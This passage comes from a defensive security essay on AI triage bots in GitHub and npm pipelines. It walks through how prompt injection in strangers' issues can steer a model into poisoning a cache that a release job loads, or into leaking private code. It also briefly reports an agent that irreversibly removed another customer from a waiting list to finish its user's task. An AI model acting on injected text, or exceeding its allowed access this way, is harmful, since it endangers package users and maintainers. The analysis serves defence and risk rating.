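GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a job shares the same access by default, so a misled agent can take login secrets and send data to any server. In an agentic workflow, the model runs in a read-only job and produces structured requests, such as "add this label". After that job ends, GitHub's software removes secrets from the output, checks it for threats and cleans up the text. Separate jobs then carry out the requests the maintainer has allowed. GitHub says this requires one extra job.

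According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository, but the model still influences the job that writes to it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says that, depending on the configuration, the permitted outputs can include publishing content or merging pull requests automatically. Allowing automatic merging therefore restores much of the agent's write access.

GitHub's claims describe a design with no published trial to compare with Granite's ten attacks. Failures in other bots show where such a design can go wrong. The reader and writer in OpenAI's duplicate-issue bot shared a working directory, which let the reader leave instructions for the writer. Google's triage example checked the model's labels but let the model choose which issues to label. GitHub's old summary template put the model's answer into a shell command.

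Separating the reading job from the writing job is therefore likely to hold for labelling if the reading job has no credentials worth stealing, the two jobs share no files or cache, and the writing job can only add labels from a fixed list to the issue that started the workflow. A stranger who fully controls the model could then only choose a wrong label. This is close to the narrow labelling capability described in the earlier discussion of confused deputies.

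The design gives less protection when the output is free text, such as a summary, because there is no fixed list of acceptable answers and anything the reader can see may end up in the text. GitLost, which Noma Security published in July 2026, showed that read access across repositories can do harm by itself. If a bot can read a company's private repositories and comment in a public one, a stranger's issue could lead it to copy private material into a comment. The maintainer's permissions would allow the writer to post that comment. A filter that removes secrets from the output would catch passwords and keys in recognisable formats, but probably not a page of confidential source code.

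The best protection against such leaks is to give the bot access to nothing private. The ordinary workflow token covers only its own repository, so a bot in a public project can read other repositories only if someone has given it a personal access token or an app's token. The maintainer presumably added that token so the bot could answer questions that span several projects, and removing it would make the bot less useful for them.

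### Identity tokens and human approval

With trusted publishing, a workflow stores no publish credential that could be stolen. The registry must instead identify the workflow correctly, and until October 2026 npm did not always do so. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that until the first release from a repository, npm identified it by its name rather than its permanent number. If the owner renamed or deleted the repository before that release, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package.

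Bloom Security found the flaw and reported it in June. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. npm also stopped accepting identity tokens from jobs started by a comment, as it already had for `pull_request_target`. These refusals prevent an outsider's comment from leading directly to a publishing job, but they don't block an attack through a cache, because the release job that loads the altered files starts normally.

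A valid identity doesn't help once the release job is compromised. The identity token contains no information about the files the job has loaded, so the registry can't distinguish a malicious program's request from one made by the maintainers' own publishing step. This is how malicious versions of the 42 TanStack packages came to have valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a later case of a compromised npm package with a valid trusted-publishing record.

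Signing packages would have the same weakness if the pipeline held the key. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* describes developers arguing over this. Some wanted npm to support signatures by a package's author, as Linux distributions do. Another replied that a compromised build system would sign the malicious packages too. Both can be right, because signing requires the maintainer to act when the key is on the maintainer's own device, but not when it is in the pipeline.

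Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, requires a human maintainer to approve each version. InfoQ quotes a commenter, pimterry, on why this helps even after a workflow is compromised: "The workflow never sees any keys that can publish independently." To publish, an attacker would still have to take over a maintainer's account or persuade the maintainer to approve.

Approval works best against unexpected releases. With approval required, a TanStack maintainer would have found 84 unexplained versions waiting and would surely have stopped to ask why. Approval is weaker if the attacker alters a release that the maintainer has just started. The version number, timing and provenance would all look right, so the maintainer would notice only by comparing the package's contents with the source code. There seems to be no published test of how often maintainers make this comparison or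 catch a tampered package.

Someone also has to take the time to approve every release. That is reasonable for a monthly version but tiresome for a nightly one, so projects may be tempted to leave their nightly packages on direct publishing. Cline's nightly workflow had the weaker protection. InfoQ calls staged publishing one of the strongest protections and says adoption was uneven while it was optional. The September default covers only new configurations, so projects with older ones have to make the change themselves.

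If a bad version is published, other changes limit how far it spreads. GitHub says Dependabot now waits three days before proposing an ordinary update. The malicious nx versions were available for four hours and the unauthorised Cline version for about eight, so projects relying on Dependabot would have avoided both. Version 12 of npm also stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user has approved them. Neither change protects someone who installs the newest version by hand and then runs it.

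### Which attacks these limits would have blocked

The routes used in the Cline, nx and TanStack attacks are known well enough to judge how the main limits would have held against them. The answers below are judgements because nobody has repeated the attacks with the limits in place. For Cline, they assume the route through the triage bot, which the thief may or may not have used.

| Limit | Cline | Nx | TanStack |
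|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only workflow token in the entry job | No, because the route used the cache | Yes | No, because the token was already read-only |
| Read-only cache for untrusted triggers | Yes | No, because the route didn't use a cache | Yes |
| Release job that loads no cache | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusted publishing without approval | No, because code in the release job could still publish | Only if limited to a protected environment | No, because TanStack already used it |
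| Approval of each release | Yes, unless a maintainer approved the bad version | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception |

Approval is the only limit that appears to work in all three cases, and it depends on the approver paying attention. The narrower token would have stopped only the nx attack. A project that can make only one change this week should probably require approval for releases. The next change should be to remove the cache from its release job.

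Cline's row for approval applies only to npm. The project also published through two editor marketplaces, where npm's staged publishing has no effect.

### What workflow scanners find

All of these limits require someone to notice that a bot has too much authority. Scanners can help by checking workflow files automatically. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine free scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft.

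The number of excessive permissions reported varied widely between scanners, from 24 for actionlint to 2,349 for scorecard. Much of the difference comes from their definitions. scorecard flags any file that doesn't declare permissions at the top, whether or not the job is dangerous. Another scanner, poutine, checks permissions only in riskier situations, such as workflows that outsiders can influence, and reported 47.

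The researchers checked 54 workflows by hand to see which reports were right. They found 52 weaknesses of the three kinds most relevant to bots: excessive permissions, unsafe use of outside input, and triggers that give outsiders access to a privileged job. Three of the scanners look for all three kinds.

| Scanner | Share of its reports that were correct | Share of the 52 weaknesses it found |
|---|---|---|
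| zizmor | About 40% | 71% |
| scorecard | 61% | 60% |
| poutine | 40% | 4% |

zizmor found the most, about 37 of the 52, but more than half of its reports were false alarms. poutine found about two. A maintainer who ran only poutine and saw no warnings would have learned very little. Fares and colleagues recommend combining scanners that cover different weaknesses. That also means more false alarms to sort through, and developers in the survey by Kubo and colleagues already cared most about keeping upkeep low.

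These percentages are rough because the hand-checked sample was small and the researchers picked it for variety. The scanners dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so current versions may do better. Large companies tend to follow stricter practices than small projects.

The larger problem for pipeline bots is a gap in the scanners' rules. The study sorts these rules into ten kinds of weakness, none of which covers a stranger's text reaching a language model's prompt. zizmor does warn about the reuse of caches, but its category for altered files and caches produced 3,620 reports in 1,969 of the workflows, nearly three-quarters of the total. A maintainer can't use a warning that common to identify which labelling job can reach a release.

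Another approach is to monitor jobs while they run. GitHub is testing a network firewall that logs a workflow's outgoing connections, which could reveal a job sending credentials to an unfamiliar server. For now the firewall only records traffic, so a credential would already have been sent by the time anyone read the log.

### Revoking credentials after an attack

Once a credential has leaked, the owner has to cancel it before someone uses it. GitHub made this faster in 2026. In March, it extended its revocation service to GitHub App tokens, so people can cancel one they find anywhere in public. In June, it gave companies a way to cancel all of a user's GitHub credentials at once.

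These tools don't cover credentials that other services issued. A stolen npm token remains valid until someone cancels it at npm, and Cline deleted the wrong token there. Cline would have found the mistake by testing whether npm still accepted the old token.

With trusted publishing, maintainers may have no token to revoke, because each identity token expires within minutes. But a compromised release job can request a new one on its next run, so the maintainers have to remove the job's right to publish at the registry. They can restore it only after deleting the altered cache and closing the route used to alter it.

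Cancelling a credential also does not undo the changes an attacker has already made. In September 2026, two compromised actions came back into use on GitHub with their malicious version tags still in place. *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026) reports that this exposed thousands of repositories to the malware again. Any workflow that used those actions by the affected tags would have run the malicious code with its own job's credentials, even if the attacker had lost all access.

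## Rating a bot by its task or by its authority

A project with dozens of workflows can't apply every limit at once, so its maintainers must choose which bots to fix first. They could rank the bots by how much harm a mistake in the task would do, or by the worst harm each bot could cause. The same bot can rank very differently under the two approaches, and published rating methods differ in which one they use.

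### One bot to rate

Suppose a JavaScript package with millions of users has a labelling bot that runs every night. The bot gives the issues opened since its last run to a language model, one at a time. The model has a shell, which it uses to apply a label. A wrong label wastes a few minutes of a maintainer's time.

| Permission | Needed for labelling? | Worst direct use |
|---|---|---|
| `issues: write` | Yes | Edit or relabel any issue |
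| `copilot-requests: write` | Yes, to call the model | Use up the project's paid AI quota |
| `contents: read` | No | Read code that is already public |
| Write access to the default branch's cache | No | Replace files that other jobs load |

The job holds no publish credential or stored secret. Because it runs on a schedule, GitHub's June 2026 restriction doesn't stop it from writing to the cache.

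A maintainer traces the bot's authority by starting with what its job can write, which here is issues and the cache. No other bot in this project reads issues, so writing to them gives the bot no further authority. But the release job loads the cache. That job is a trusted publisher, and npm accepts its packages without a maintainer's approval. The bot's authority therefore includes releasing a new version to every user.

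### Rating the task

The European Union's AI Act can lower a system's risk rating because its task is narrow. The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk and gives their providers extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in certain regulated products or if its use is listed in Annex III. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because its purpose is "a narrow procedural task".

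*Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of such tasks, including sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicates among a large number of applications. A bot that labels issues and spots duplicates does much the same work.

However, the exemption does not apply to pipeline bots. It applies only to systems that Annex III would otherwise cover, and the *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists areas including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Labelling bug reports is not a listed use.

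The exemption is still useful as an analogy, since a maintainer who installs a triage bot without much thought probably reasons similarly. According to the recital, a system with a narrow task poses limited risk because it doesn't affect the substance of a decision. That makes sense for a program that sorts job applications, which would cause harm mainly through people acting on its output. But the labelling bot could cause a bad release even if nobody ever looked at its labels.

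Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow. A project could adopt a similar rule for its own bots, rating any bot that can reach a publish credential as high-risk even if its task is small.

### Rating the worst consequence

US federal agencies rate their computer systems by how much harm a security breach could do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the method in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. An agency considers three kinds of loss separately: disclosure of information (confidentiality), improper changes to it (integrity) and loss of access to it (availability). It rates the impact of each as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

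A system then takes the highest rating of any information it contains, which NIST calls the high-water mark. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds both live sensor data and routine administrative information. The administrative information rates low on everything, but false or missing sensor data could be disastrous, so the whole system rates high for integrity and availability.

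NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, again applies the highest rating to the whole system. One high rating makes a system high-impact, because a breach of one kind usually leads to the others. The agency must then start from the strictest of three sets of security controls.

The labelling bot's rating depends on where the maintainer draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the labelling job, it holds public issues and their labels, and its rating is low. If the system also includes the release job, the integrity rating is high, because a malicious version of the software could harm millions of users.

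A footnote in FIPS 199 suggests using the wider boundary, since it requires agencies to protect password files and cryptographic keys at the level of the most sensitive information on the system. But a maintainer could follow this rule and still miss the labelling bot, which has no such file and only influences a job that can request a credential. According to another footnote, the standard rates information and leaves out running programs "in the interest of simplification", on the assumption that the information gives a good enough worst case. Here the danger comes from one program influencing another, so the maintainer should draw the boundary around everything the bot can reach.

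These standards bind only US federal agencies, though NIST invites other organisations to use them.

### Rating combinations of powers

Two methods designed for language models check for powers that are dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Malicious text in the untrusted content can cause an agent with all three to send private data to an attacker. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

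The labelling bot has only two of the three, because its repository is public and its job holds no secrets, so it passes this test even though it can reach npm. Willison was writing about data theft, and an attacker can poison a release without stealing any private data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and also covers changes. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

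- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval of its actions.

The labelling job has A and C, so on its own it satisfies the rule. The release job has B and C, and its maintainers believe it reads only trusted files, so it appears to satisfy the rule too. Together the jobs have all three properties, because a stranger who influences the labelling job can also influence the release job through the cache. Meta's explanation of the rule allows for this by advising developers to focus on breaking the path from A through B to C, but a maintainer who checks each job separately would not see that path.

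Willison also objected to the rule's treatment of A and C. Meta's diagram marked this pair as "safe", but he points out in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent can do harm by changing things even if it has no access to anything sensitive. A labelling bot might apply a few hundred wrong labels, while a bot that comments where other bots read could do much more harm. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and lists excessive privileges among the threats the rule doesn't deal with.

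### Rating what the task does not need

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, compares an agent's powers with its purpose. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions to three causes: functions the agent doesn't need, permissions it doesn't need, and high-impact actions that nobody has to approve. In the main example, an assistant whose task is to read and summarise incoming email uses a plugin that can also send messages, and a malicious email leads it to forward private information to the attacker. The developer could have used a read-only plugin, a read-only credential, or a rule that the user must send each message personally.

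By this method, the shell is a function the labelling bot doesn't need, and its write access to the cache is also unnecessary. A program that adds one label from a fixed list would do the same work. The bot doesn't need read access to the code either, but that access is harmless in a public repository.

Of these methods, only this one finds the fault by looking at the labelling job alone, and it works only if the reviewer remembers to count cache access as a permission. It also doesn't measure severity, since it describes unnecessary cache access the same way in a project that never publishes anything as in this one.

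### Government guidance in 2026

On May 1, 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). The risks it lists include privilege escalation, in which a program gains rights nobody meant it to have. It recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

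Rating a bot by its task is a different test from rating it by its authority. The labelling bot passes the task test, so an organisation that applied only that test would approve it. However, the agencies also warn in their conclusion, as ASIS International quotes it, that the risks become harder to contain as organisations give agents greater authority.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an August incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request, and could not reverse the change. In response, the agency repeated its advice to restrict agents to low-risk tasks. But the harm came from what the agent was able to change, so limiting its access would have been the more direct remedy.

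NIST has not yet decided how to set such limits. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They list automated deployment pipelines as a possible case to study, but the initial work excludes external agents from untrusted sources. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew over 600 formal responses, and in November the demonstration project was still in planning. In October, NIST's project to adapt its security controls to AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases.

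A maintainer who wants an official method for rating a pipeline bot by its authority therefore has to adapt one written for something else.

### The chance that someone succeeds

None of the ratings so far includes how likely an attack is to work. Let p be the chance that one malicious issue steers the model. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

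1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 500, this is about 99.3%. Even odds take only 69 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

The same arithmetic supports Willison's complaint about products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If every attack that gets past such a filter succeeds, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

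Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If one malicious text in a hundred always works on a given model and the other 99 never do, an attacker who sends 500 different texts, chosen at random, still has a 99.3% chance of success, but one who sends the same text 500 times has a 1% chance. An attacker who tests texts on a private copy of the model can do better than either by sending only a text that has already worked there.

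To cause a bad release, an attacker who has steered the model also needs the altered files to work and to be in the cache when the release job runs. If half of the successful injections got that far, p would fall to 0.5%, and 500 independent attempts would still give about a 92% chance of at least one bad release. A better model would lower p, and a limit on how many issues one account can open would lower n, but a maintainer can't know n in advance because strangers choose how many attempts to make.

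### Two changes to the bot

Suppose the maintainers replace the nightly schedule with a manual start. One of them reads each new issue and runs the bot on it if it looks genuine. If only 20 malicious issues get through, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 99.3% to 18.2%, assuming p is still 1%. But p may be higher, because an issue written to fool a maintainer is probably written more carefully and can contain instructions that the maintainer doesn't see. At p = 10%, the chance would be about 88%.

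The bot has the same access as before. A manually started job can still write to the cache, and the text it reads still comes from strangers. But an attacker now needs a maintainer's unwitting help to reach npm, which makes an attack slower and less certain to succeed.

Suppose instead that they keep the schedule but make the release job download fresh dependencies. Strangers can try to steer the model as often as before, and in 500 attempts one will almost certainly succeed. But the worst results are now wrong labels, edited issues and an exhausted AI quota, because no other job in this project loads the cache.

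| Method | Original bot | Only maintainers start it | Release job loads no cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task, by analogy with the AI Act | Low | Low | Low |
| High-water mark, labelling job alone | Low | Low | Low |
| High-water mark, everything the bot can reach | High | High | Low |
| Lethal trifecta | Two of three powers | Two of three powers | Two of three powers |
| Rule of Two, labelling job alone | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
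| Rule of Two, everything the bot can reach | Broken | Broken | Satisfied |
| OWASP's excessive agency | Unneeded shell and cache access | Unneeded shell and cache access | Unneeded shell and cache access |

The change that makes the package safe affects the rating only in the two rows that include the bot's reach. The manual start doesn't affect any rating, because these methods rate what could happen, not how often it would happen.

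OWASP's row stays the same in the last column because the maintainers changed the release workflow, not the bot. The bot's surplus cache access is harmless for now. But if someone later adds a job that loads the cache and publishes test versions, the bot will be able to reach npm again without any change to its own file. This is a good reason to remove the surplus access as well as the link to npm.

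### Objections to rating by authority

#### Nearly every bot would be critical

In a project where all jobs share a cache with the release job, tracing what each bot can reach could give the labeller, the link checker and the test runner the same top rating, which wouldn't help anyone decide where to start.

Rating bots by their authority shows when they share a route to publishing. If six bots reach npm through one cache, the maintainers can lower all six ratings with one edit to the release workflow. That takes much less work than treating each labelling bot as a high-impact system with the strictest controls.

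Bots that still share the top rating need a finer scale. A NIST control, reproduced in *RA-2 Security Categorization*, lets organisations subdivide the three impact levels. A project could rank these bots by how many people install the package and by how many people would have to make a mistake for an attack to succeed. A bot that an attacker can exploit without anyone's help should rank above one where the attack needs a maintainer to approve a release.

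#### Tracing takes too long and goes out of date

The trace for the example took a few sentences because the project was imaginary. A trace of a real project has to cover every workflow, the owner's settings and any outside services. It can become wrong when anyone edits a workflow or when GitHub changes how it manages caches, as GitHub did a month before Cline installed its triage bot.

Most projects have far fewer publish credentials than bots, so a maintainer can save work by tracing backwards from each release job. The maintainer lists what the job loads, who can start it and what the registry accepts from it. Anything on the list that no bot can influence needs no further tracing. The maintainer can then repeat the check when a listed item changes, rather than whenever any file in the repository does.

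This answers only part of the objection. A backward trace can still miss a link nobody knew about, and a low rating based on an incomplete trace may be worse than no rating, because it gives people a reason to stop looking. A volunteer with little time may be wiser to skip the trace and require approval for every release.

#### Likelihood should count

A catastrophic but very unlikely event may deserve less attention than a small problem that happens every week. FIPS 199 allows for this by stating that agencies should use its impact ratings together with information about threats and vulnerabilities.

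Past incidents are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. OWASP (2026) says that its newest list of risks for language-model applications draws on research into thousands of real incidents. Yet prompt injection, which it ranks first, would not make the top ten by incident count alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few people were attempting them. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third on the same list, which reflects practitioners' concern more than a measured rise in harm.

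Rough figures can still help. Suppose the labelling bot makes 100 mistakes a year and each takes up five minutes, or about eight hours in total, while a malicious release would make the maintainers and users lose 2,000 hours. The release is then the larger expected loss if its chance of happening in a given year is above about 0.4%, or one in 240. A public bot with a shell and a route to npm is probably above that threshold, and a maintainer can judge this without a precise estimate.

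Likelihood is therefore most useful for deciding which of two dangerous bots to fix first. It is a weak reason to leave a route open, because a new model, a published attack or a determined stranger can quickly change the odds.

#### Tight limits could make the bot useless

A labeller works just as well without shell access, as OpenAI found with its Codex labeller. But a bot that investigates bug reports may need to run the code, and, as Booth and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance every command it will need. Meta concedes that some useful agents won't easily fit its rule, such as a background process that human approval would disrupt.

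In many of these cases, the maintainers can keep the bot's tools unchanged and limit what its work can affect. They can let an investigating bot run any command if it works on an isolated machine, with no shared cache and no credentials beyond the right to comment. This makes the release job slower, and someone has to maintain the separation.

That approach fails when the task itself requires the authority. A bot that merges its own fixes and publishes them overnight needs the right to publish, so rearranging caches will not change its rating. Its owners can require approval and give up the overnight release, or keep the release and accept that a stranger's bug report might influence what their users receive.
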